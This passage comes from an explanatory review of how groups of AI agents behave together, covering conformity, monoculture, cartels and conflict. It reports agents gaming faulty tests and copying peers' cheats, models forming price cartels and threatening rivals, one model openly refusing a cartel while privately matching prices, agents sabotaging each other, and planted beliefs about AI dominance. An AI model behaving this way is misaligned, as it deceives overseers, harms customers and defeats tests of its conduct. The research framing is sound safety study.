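The models adjusted in the right direction, and were much better than people at matching but worse at differing. They generally understood the second task, and often wrote in their reasoning that they should pick an obscure answer. But two copies that look for an obscure answer may well find the same one. The models did better when Ballestero and colleagues had them write a long list of answers and then pick one at random. Copies then agreed only 12% of the time.

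Using different models helps, as the last column shows, but models from different companies still share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models and found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had guessed among the wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

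### When a better algorithm makes everyone worse off

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that they will all fail together in unusual conditions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that monoculture can do harm in normal conditions too, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than anything it replaces.

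In one model, two firms each hire one person. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it.

For example, suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. In one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a ranking's probability is divided by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. Suppose this factor is 2 for the evaluators and 2.15 for the algorithm. The algorithm then puts the best candidate first 59% of the time, compared with 57% for an evaluator. The table gives the expected value of a firm's hire.

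| | Other firm uses its evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its evaluator** | 6.21 | 6.15 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 6.36 | 6.17 |

The firms face a prisoner's dilemma. The algorithm is the better choice whatever the other firm does, so both use it, and each ends up with 6.17 instead of 6.21. When both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire always gets the second name on the shared list. With its own evaluator, it would often get that evaluator's first choice, and any mistake in the first firm's ranking would be less likely to affect it.

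The loss in this example is less than 1%. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example in which it is about 4%, and show that there is no loss under one common model of ranking errors. They left open how large the loss could be. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) showed that any equilibrium keeps at least half the best possible welfare, for any number of firms and algorithms. Their proof assumes that no candidate has negative value and, roughly, that every source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If sources are badly biased, there is no limit to the loss.

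A loss of a few per cent would be hard to notice, because each firm would see only that the algorithm did better than the firm's own evaluator. To find the loss, someone would have to compare whole markets with and without the shared algorithm.

### When similarity helps

If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, two copies of it will always make the same choice. This hurts them in the minority game, but helps when they need to choose a common file format or agree on which way to move for an ambulance. Similarity would have helped the 18 agents that chose the same branch name if they had needed to find each other's work without talking.

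*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 13 models in a range of one-off games. The agents couldn't communicate, but knew that they were playing copies of themselves. Scores ran from −1 for the worst possible joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 equal to the worst symmetric equilibrium. Most models scored above 0 in games that rewarded choosing the same action. When the two agents needed to choose different actions, several small open models scored below −0.5, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well. So copies of some models can choose different actions when they need to, though these games had only two players and at most ten actions.

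Similarity can even help in a prisoner's dilemma. If the agents that share a server are certain to make the same choice, they can only get 3 each by holding back or 1 each by flooding, so a loyal agent might hold back. Game theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. In practice, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about 0.5 in this game, and most of the small models scored between 0.2 and 0.65.

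These gains largely disappeared in bigger groups, when Sinishaw and colleagues had the small models play in two teams of two or three agents each. With three actions to choose from, almost every model did worse than the equilibrium in almost every game, including the ones that rewarded matching.

Similarity is also useful when agents share a correct judgement and can act on it without interfering with each other. In the study by Ross and colleagues, increasing the share of AI traders kept prices closer to an asset's true value when their information was right, but pushed prices further from it when they all read the same false commentary.

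Making agents more varied therefore makes it harder for them to make the same choice when they need to. When Ballestero and colleagues raised the models' temperature, a setting that makes their output more random, copies got better at making different choices but worse at making the same one. Giving each agent its own role or time slot avoids this trade-off, because agents with different instructions can act differently while still reasoning the same way.

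## Can a group adopt behaviour that its members reject when alone?

Agents that reason alike can make the same choice even if they don't notice one another. They can also become alike by watching one another, which may lead a group to adopt behaviour that none of its members would have adopted alone. A simple way to study this is to show an agent the others' views before asking for its own.

### Majority against bias

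De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, using nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions on subjects from gun control to cats and dogs. Each group usually had 50 agents, all running on the same model. At each step, one agent chosen at random saw a list of the others' opinions and replied with the opinion it supported. It had no memory of earlier steps, and the prompt offered no reward and didn't ask for agreement.

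Two forces explain nearly all the replies: the pull of the majority and the model's own bias. Let m be the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B, so m is 1 if everyone supports A and −1 if everyone supports B. The probability that an agent picks A is close to

½ (1 + tanh[β(m + h)]).

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, so the probability rises from 0 to 1. The parameter β measures how strongly the majority pulls the agent. If β is 0, the agent picks either side with equal probability, and if it is large, the agent nearly always joins the bigger side. The bias h makes the agent respond as if A's lead were larger by h. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to point the same way as the others while an outside field favours one direction.

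The share of agents supporting A stays constant when it equals the probability that an agent picks A, so m = tanh[β(m + h)]. Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.1. An agent facing an evenly split group then picks A 60% of the time, so A is the model's default. A group that starts evenly split settles on A with about 99% support. But if fewer than about 40% of the agents support A at the start, the group settles on B with about 97% support, although every agent is still biased towards A.

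This trap exists only if β is above 1 and the size of the bias is below

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. With β = 2, the limit is about 0.27. A model with that much bias picks A 74% of the time when the group is evenly split, so even a fairly strong preference can lose to a majority.

More than 60% of the opinion pairs met the condition for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 Mini. De Marzo and colleagues checked the prediction by starting groups with 95% of the agents holding the opinion they were biased against. The formula was good at predicting which groups would keep that opinion and which would return to the one they favoured. Groups of Gemma agents always ended up preferring renewable energy to fossil fuels, however their opinions were split at the start. On whether to classify people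 by gender self-identification or biological sex, they chose self-identification if they started evenly split, but biological sex if about 90% of them started with that view.

### Tipping a group for good

A group that has settled on its default can still be pushed out of it. De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents that always supported B, and later removed them. If there are z stubborn agents for every ordinary one, and M is the balance of opinion in the whole group, the resting points satisfy

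M = tanh[β(M + h)] − z(1 + M).

As z rises, the resting point near A eventually disappears and the group moves to B. If the condition for the trap holds, the group stays at B after the stubborn agents leave, because each remaining agent now sees a majority for B, even though none of them remembers the stubborn agents.

In the example with β = 2 and h = 0.1, it takes 15 stubborn agents to tip a group of 50. Bringing the group back takes only six stubborn supporters of A, because the bias favours A. The damage a minority does can last, but a smaller minority can repair it through the same mechanism if someone notices it.

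On average, the experiments matched the predicted tipping points well. In some cases, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the group were enough to tip it, but it could take many more. De Marzo and colleagues illustrate a permanent shift on the question about gender, with 35 stubborn agents among 50 ordinary Gemma agents. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents shifted the 50 ordinary ones only until the stubborn agents left. Agents respond to the opinions they see, so a few that post constantly could look like a majority, and the number of stubborn agents is therefore not quite the right measure.

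Conformity was easy in these votes because the agents saw no arguments, had nothing at stake, and replied after little or no reasoning. An agent that had to defend its view might be less likely to change it, or it might find good reasons to join the majority.

### Group size

How strongly agents follow the majority depends on how many agents there are. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) measured this using the same kind of vote between two meaningless options, so bias played no part. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026, and AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* gives its final title as *AI agents can coordinate via majority following beyond human scale*.

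Without bias, the theory predicts three outcomes. If β is below 1, the group stays roughly evenly split. If β is above about half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, everyone soon agrees. Between these values, one side keeps a majority, but unanimity could take too long to reach in practice. The threshold for quick agreement is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, β falls as the group grows while the threshold rises, so there is a size beyond which the group can't agree. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study. When 150 Llama agents repeatedly voted and split up according to their choices, they broke into smaller groups that held together, one of which had 25 members.

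The phrase "beyond human scale" compares these limits with the estimated 150 to 300 people who can maintain a stable social group. The comparison is loose because, as Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, whereas these agents only saw a list of choices. De Marzo told Öz that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

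More capable models generally followed the majority more closely. This helps when a group needs a common convention, but it also lets a majority override a wider range of biases, so the later study of opinions predicts that the trap will become more common as models improve. Large groups of weaker models may avoid the trap only because they can't agree on anything. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had agents try to settle on a number when none of them preferred a particular one. Agreement was unreliable even when every agent was honest, and it got worse as groups grew, mostly because discussions stalled or ran out of time.

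Size has a different effect when agents can't see the whole group. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a naming game in which agents meet in random pairs and each chooses one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't, and each agent remembers its last five meetings. To simulate very large groups, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, then sampled the agents' choices from those probabilities.

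Groups usually agreed on a word, but it was not always the one their members had favoured at first. With 24 agents, interaction could strengthen a preference, create one where the agents had been neutral, or reverse an existing one. For example, Llama agents favoured "straight" over "gay" when alone, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Groups of different models also reached different results from almost the same starting point. Given "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

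A model's first choice is a poor guide to which word the group will adopt, because it covers only the first meeting. If agents give up one word more readily than the other after a mismatch, the group can adopt the second word even if most agents start with the first.

The result in a small group often depends on luck in the early meetings, but in a large group the luck averages out and the same word wins every time. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A test with ten agents could therefore miss a tendency that is certain to appear in a full deployment.

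### How cheating spreads

Choosing the less favoured of two words breaks no rule, but *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents would copy something they had been told not to do. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. The study consists of 17 preregistered experiments, with designs and predictions fixed in advance, and 20,111 agents, some of them counted once in each of several rounds. Most ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

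Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade any trick to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An honest agent would either fail the test or report it. In the first experiment, 7% of the agents working alone cheated.

Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' previous submissions. An automatic check labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

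A teammate's example explains only part of the rise from 7% to 94%. A third of team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. A follow-up experiment traced this to one sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated. When Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated when the record showed none and 96% when it showed one. The figures were 9% and 86% for GPT-4.1, and 17% and 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. These effects are still very large, but many Luna agents cheated without an example when the instructions were slightly different.

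A teammate's cheat seems to spread both because it looks like permission and because it shows other agents how to cheat. Agents copied the identical cheat much more often when the record labelled it accepted, and adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, which supports the first explanation. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated anyway, which is hard to explain unless they had learned how from what they saw.

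Vaid tested whether cheating could spread from a single agent, using 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among the rest, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

It is less clear whether this amounts to a new norm. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, so most of the effect disappeared. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem, so cheating there looks more like a trick that passed between neighbours than a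 lasting change in what the group would tolerate.

Vaid's tasks were also unusually favourable to cheating, because no honest solution could pass. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, show why this matters. Suppose each agent sees k accepted submissions from earlier agents. If exactly one of them is a cheat, the agent cheats successfully with probability θ. If none is, it passes honestly with probability u. While cheats are rare, their share of accepted work is multiplied at each step by about

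kθ / u.

With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, cheating dies out if agents can solve 60% of the tasks honestly (a factor of 0.83) but spreads if they can solve only 40% (a factor of 1.25). Honest successes reduce cheating because they give later agents something else to copy. Vaid's experiments had no honest successes to copy, so 94% is probably closer to a worst case than to what a typical software team would see.

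### Stopping the spread

Hu and colleagues deliberately trained agents in a way that produced cheating, then placed them among ordinary agents. Some models often copied the cheats, but many hardly ever did. Code review, either by the agent that wrote the code or by a separate one, reduced the number of cheats that got through. The separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

In Vaid's study, a warning from an honest agent prevented most cheating if it came early enough. A message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two. But once the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept work only if it also passes tests the agents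 can't see.

Ideas may be easier to stop from spreading than tricks that work. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to plant beliefs in teams of six coding agents. They gave one agent a belief and the goal of spreading it, using instructions that another model had repeatedly rewritten to make them more contagious. They counted another agent as infected only if its own memory file clearly advocated the belief by the end.

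Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, spread better than harmful ones. The belief that AI should dominate humans took hold among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Beliefs spread poorly when the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to pass the belief on. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited.

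The low rates may partly reflect how hard it is to deliberately invent an idea that spreads. Even so, the contrast with Vaid's results makes sense, because an agent with code to write can use a cheat to solve its immediate problem but gains nothing from a love of whales.

### Were the agents ever aligned?

These experiments would be weak evidence about well-aligned agents if the agents in them were badly aligned to begin with. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) raises this objection after reviewing four studies of groups, including the one on opinions and majorities. The studies define alignment differently, and none established that its agents were perfectly aligned before they met. The admission is more telling because it weakens evidence for the paper's own position that good conduct by individuals doesn't carry over to groups.

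Another of the four, *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), compared single agents with organisations of agents on tasks such as consulting. The organisations did better on business goals and worse on ethics. In a sample of 90 organisations, adding even a few agents with prompts optimised for business results lowered the ethics score without a matching gain in performance. According to Großmann, the other two studies found that agents with a shared cooperative goal began to pursue conflicting goals when they could talk privately, and that groups reached different decisions when the agents acted in a different order.

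The same question applies to the studies of naming, cheating and planted beliefs, which Großmann doesn't discuss. The table lists what each study treated as good or normal behaviour outside the group's influence, and what part of its result still holds if the agents were not fully aligned.

| Study | What "aligned alone" meant | What the result still shows |
|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues, opinions | Choosing the model's default opinion when the group is evenly split | A majority can override a default, whether the default is good or bad |
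| De Marzo and colleagues, meaningless options | Nothing, since neither option was better | Agents can agree without being asked to |
| Flint and colleagues | Choosing the word the model favours before any meetings | Interaction can create or reverse a preference |
| Vaid | Obeying an explicit rule, which 7% of lone agents broke | Seeing a cheat can turn a weak tendency into a strong one |
| Hu and colleagues | Not having had the training that produced the cheating | Agents can pick up cheating from others without that training |
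| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Doing ordinary coding work with no planted belief | Persuasion can divert some models from their work |
| *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* | The ethical quality of a single agent's solution | Organising agents can make their ethics worse |

The objection is strongest against the studies of opinions and words. A model's default is not the same as human values, and Flint and colleagues say explicitly that they are not measuring misalignment with human values. If the default were harmful, a majority that overrode it would be an improvement. De Marzo and colleagues inferred the default from how agents responded to groups and did not measure it in an agent that was alone.

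Vaid's study comes closer to the ordinary meaning of alignment, because the agents broke a clear instruction. But the effect of the single sentence about acceptance shows that they were not reliably obedient beforehand. The same doubt applies outside the laboratory. In a 2026 security test, OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on a real company, and some cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue. However, Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, thinks they were probably already misbehaving when they found one another.

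How much the objection matters depends on what "fully aligned" means. If it means behaving well in any company, a fully aligned agent can't drift by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Großmann warns of a similar mistake elsewhere in the paper, where he notes that if every bad outcome counts as proof of misalignment, the claim that an agent was misaligned can't be tested. If "fully aligned" means passing developers' tests of single agents, the objection is much weaker. An agent that breaks a rule 7% of the time alone and 94% of the time in a team has a weakness that testing it alone badly understates, whether or not it is called aligned.

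To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to take agents that behave well alone under many different instructions and put them together. In Vaid's study, Claude Opus 5.5 came closest to such an agent. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. This suggests that an agent can resist a cheating teammate's influence, at least on one kind of task. But Hu and colleagues found that an earlier model from the same company, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so each model's resistance has to be tested with other agents present.

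## Do competing agents drift towards cartels or towards conflict?

A group of agents can be stable and still do harm. The standard example is a cartel, in which sellers jointly keep prices high. Their prices settle, return to the same level after a disturbance and follow a norm that every seller keeps, so the cartel meets every condition for global stability except an acceptable outcome. Competing agents that don't form a cartel may fight instead. Recent experiments with language models have produced both cartels and conflict.

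### Why high prices can last

Suppose three vending machines stand side by side and sell the same drink. The agent running each machine pays $1.50 a bottle and charges $2.15. Customers buy 90 bottles a day from the cheapest machine, or 30 from each if the prices are equal. Each agent then earns 30 × $0.65 = $19.50 a day. An agent that cuts its price to $2.14 gets every customer and earns 90 × $0.64 = $57.60, which is $38.10 more. If the machines operated for only one day, a loyal agent would make that cut.

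If they trade every day, the other two can respond. Suppose they see the cut the next morning and charge $1.50 from then on. The agent that undercut them now earns $19.50 a day less than it used to, so within two days it is worse off than if it had kept its price up.

An agent may care less about later profits than about today's. Let δ be the weight it gives to a day's profit compared with the same profit a day earlier. It keeps to the high price if

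$19.50 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) ≥ $38.10,

which is true when δ is at least about 0.66. In general, if a seller earns C a day at the high price, D on the day it undercuts and P a day afterwards, the condition is

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P).

The sellers can keep prices high without an agreement, as long as each expects the others to respond to a price cut. That threat is believable because once the others charge $1.50, no seller gains by charging more alone. This is tacit collusion, and it is an equilibrium of the repeated game.

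With n sellers, collusion is sustainable only if δ, the weight a seller puts on next period's profit relative to this period's, is at least roughly 1 − 1/n, because a seller that undercuts takes n times its usual share. The threshold is ½ for two sellers and ⅞ for eight, which is why economists expect collusion to be harder in crowded markets. But a firm that discounts future profits by 10% a year and can change prices daily has a δ of about 0.9997, so impatience would hardly ever break up even a large cartel. The greater obstacle is that sellers may not notice a price cut or may not trust the others to respond to it.

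In *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, Ghaemi applies the folk theorem of repeated games to language-model sellers. Under this theorem, patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone. Those outcomes include low prices as well as collusive ones, so the theorem shows that collusion is possible, but not that agents will arrive at it.

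Most of the extra 65 cents a bottle is a transfer from customers to sellers, which doesn't change total social welfare. Welfare falls because some people stop buying. Someone willing to pay $1.90 for a drink that costs $1.50 won't buy it at $2.15, so the 40 cents of benefit is lost.

### Pricing software before language models

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple programs can find such an equilibrium by themselves. Q-learning algorithms set prices against one another in a simulated market. They couldn't communicate and had no instruction to cooperate, yet they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, its rival cut prices too, and then both gradually returned to the high level. The algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of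 rounds to learn this, which is more experimenting than most real sellers could practically do.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers couldn't observe which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Stations with no nearby competitor didn't raise their margins after adopting the software. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted it.

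This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only helped stations predict demand, a station without competitors should have gained too. But the evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred which stations had the software and couldn't see how it set prices.

Early work on language models found a different kind of restraint. Ghaemi reports that Lin and colleagues (2024) gave agents several products to sell and told them to maximise profit. The agents tended to specialise in different products and charged prices well above the competitive level without communicating. Specialisation alone isn't suspicious, since a seller ought to concentrate on what it can supply cheaply. It becomes market division when each seller stays out of the others' products and uses the lack of competition to charge more.

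### Language models as sellers

Language models can form cartels without thousands of rounds of trial and error, because their training data describes how cartels work. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game where each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent warned the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market. By round 3, they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

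When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices don't prove it. Sellers of identical goods also end up with identical prices when competition is fierce, because nobody buys from the more expensive one. Prices would be close to wholesale under competition and well above it in a cartel, but Anthropic doesn't report how high they were.

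*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports elevated prices among sellers that had no explicit communication channel. Warning the agents not to collude often failed when collusion was profitable and nothing in the environment prevented it. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, sellers in a simulated auction could chat, and one agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro told the rest, "We must stay firm and not undercut." In another game, a seller organised a rota for who would trade.

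It is unclear how much the number of sellers matters. According to Ghaemi, collusion between language-model sellers is very stable in pairs, breaks down occasionally in groups of three or four, and is hard to sustain in groups of five or more. This agrees with the formula, but for the larger groups Ghaemi cites De Marzo and colleagues' study of following a majority, which did not involve sellers or prices. Some of Anthropic's groups had up to eight agents, though agreeing on a price floor is easier than keeping to one.

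### A simulated year of vending machines

A longer test comes from Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI models run businesses. In its Vending-Bench Arena, several agents each manage a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. They can email each other, trade and send money. According to the instructions quoted in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, each agent had to maximise its profits relative to the others', and after a year all but the most profitable agents would be shut down.

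Tangermann's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a cartel that appeared in early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 got its rivals to coordinate prices, raising the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. An early version of Mythos Preview made a competitor depend on it for stock, then threatened to cut off the supply to dictate the competitor's prices. Cartels and conflict can therefore occur together, since an agent can use a threat to enforce a high price.

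Training seems to have been part of the cause. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the previous model, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in withstanding hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour, so it dropped the training for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs then tested Opus 4.8 in Vending-Bench 2, a version of the test without rival machines, and found no clear cases of the earlier misconduct. The new model also earned much less. The table shows the final balance from a starting balance of $500, at two settings for how long the model reasons.

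| | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Maximum effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Opus 4.8 fell for scams and negotiated badly. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs' own account, describes a run in which the model paid over $9,000 for a worthless "membership", and reports that Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. The comparison isn't a controlled test of the training, because the two models differ in other ways, but it suggests that the same training can produce both resistance to exploitation and readiness to exploit others.

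Cartels became less common without this training but didn't stop. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels in the Arena, though less often than earlier models, whereas Anderson writes that the bad behaviours "disappeared" in Opus 4.8. The next model, Claude Fable 5, colluded more. Anthropic reports that when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only one to start a cartel. It sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, but even after adjusting for this, its rate of collusion was more than double Opus 4.8's.

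*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* notes that this result came from only five runs, so Andon Labs ran 24 more. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports cartels in 9 of 12 runs for Fable 5 and 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, figures that probably come from these additional runs. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

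Early in one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". In another case, it openly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. An agent that behaves this way could pass a test that checks only for explicit agreements.

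In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 met in the Arena. The prices in the example of the three machines come from this round. As Reece (2026) relates, quoting TechCrunch, Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Opus 5 broke agreements with its rivals too, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. (TechRepublic and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both connect a balance of $11,182 with this contest, but Opus 5 earned that on average when it ran its business alone.)

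This would have been hard to predict from Anthropic's own tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated the same day as the Arena round, describes the model as Anthropic's most aligned to date on an automated audit of behaviour, but has no section on Vending-Bench. Still, breaking agreements was not obviously the worse behaviour here. Customers gain when a member breaks a cartel agreement, so an agent that always kept its word to its rivals could do more harm.

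### Three agents and one program

Anthropic also tested what happens when agents' tasks are incompatible. Three copies of the same Claude model shared a machine, and each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

All the models it tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to protect their own work and sabotage each other's, and the sabotage became more aggressive. An episode could end with one agent shutting the others out by force, all but one giving up, or all three agreeing on a truce, but some episodes never settled.

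The models differed greatly in how the fight ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't settle at all. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos agents mostly settled within two hours, though some of the Mythos truces came only after one agent had shut the others out and then relented. More capable agents may be more likely to reach a truce, but they can also win by force sooner.

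The agents usually reached a truce when they realised that the others had different instructions, not hostile intentions. They then often cleaned up the damage, left apologies in shared files and asked for a human to step in. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents instead held a tournament to see which programming language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust, a language known for its speed, looked for measures that would favour Rust without seeming to. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their own users' instructions.

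Each agent had a legitimate task here, and the people who set the tasks created the conflict. But sabotaging a colleague's work breaks almost any developer's norms, so the fights also show a fault in the individual agents. A test with one agent and one user would have been unlikely to reveal that fault.

### What separates a cartel from a fight?

Sellers can share their gains, but at most one of three agents can have the program written in its own language. The tests also differed in whether the agents could communicate and what they knew about each other.

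| Test | Communication | Knowledge of others' goals | Can all gain? | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing game with a channel | Private messages | Probably from the start | Yes | Agreed price floors |
| Pricing game without a channel | Public prices only | Probably from the start | Yes | Identical prices |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Email | From the start | In profits, but not in rank | Cartels, some of them broken |
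| Conflicting instructions | Notes in shared files | Only after a while | No | Sabotage, then a truce or a winner by force, or no settlement |

Communication alone doesn't explain the results. The sellers matched prices without it, and the agents on the shared machine fought even though they could leave each other notes. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma could talk but all settled on the same strategy, defected at the same time and lowered their own rewards.

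Knowing the others' goals probably matters more. A seller knows its rivals want profit, so it can predict they will welcome a high price. The agents with conflicting instructions didn't know each other's goals at first and mistook interference for hostility. Many stopped fighting once they understood what the others had been told to do. Knowing the goals may not be enough by itself, because the less capable models had the same chance to find out and mostly kept fighting.

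Whether the gains can be divided affects what a deal can offer. Suppose that having the program in its own language is worth 10 to each of three agents' users, and that a fight reduces each agent's payoff by 2. If each agent is equally likely to win, fighting is worth 10/3 − 2, or about 1.3, to each. Although the agents can't split the prize, they can agree in advance to share the chances of winning it equally through a fair tournament. This avoids the loss from fighting, so it is worth about 3.3 to each.

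This works only if the tournament is close enough to fair. If the measures gave the Rust agent an 80% chance of winning, each of the others would have a 10% chance, worth 1, and would do better to fight. An agent in the Rust agent's position therefore has one reason to hide its advantage.

The Arena falls between the two cases. Sellers can share profits, but only the most profitable survive, and they can't all be that. A cartel that raises everyone's profits by the same amount doesn't improve anyone's rank, but breaking the cartel does. The fixed end date also weakens cartels, because a seller that breaks an agreement on the last day has no future profit to lose. Broken agreements are therefore to be expected under these instructions, and businesses that aren't ranked this way might find it easier to collude.

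These explanations are tentative. The pricing game varied communication while holding the other two conditions fixed, but no experiment did the same for knowledge of the others' goals or for whether the gains can be divided. A useful test would be to tell the agents about each other's instructions from the start, or offer the losers compensation, and count how many fights remained. Making peace and making cartels may draw on the same skill, since the model underlying Fable 5 and Mythos 5 started price cartels in the Arena and also reached a truce in nearly every fight. Anderson sees a similar tension in training: agents trained to work together may collude more readily, while agents trained to compete and resist exploitation may end up in needless conflict.

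### Is it poor exploration or the prompt?

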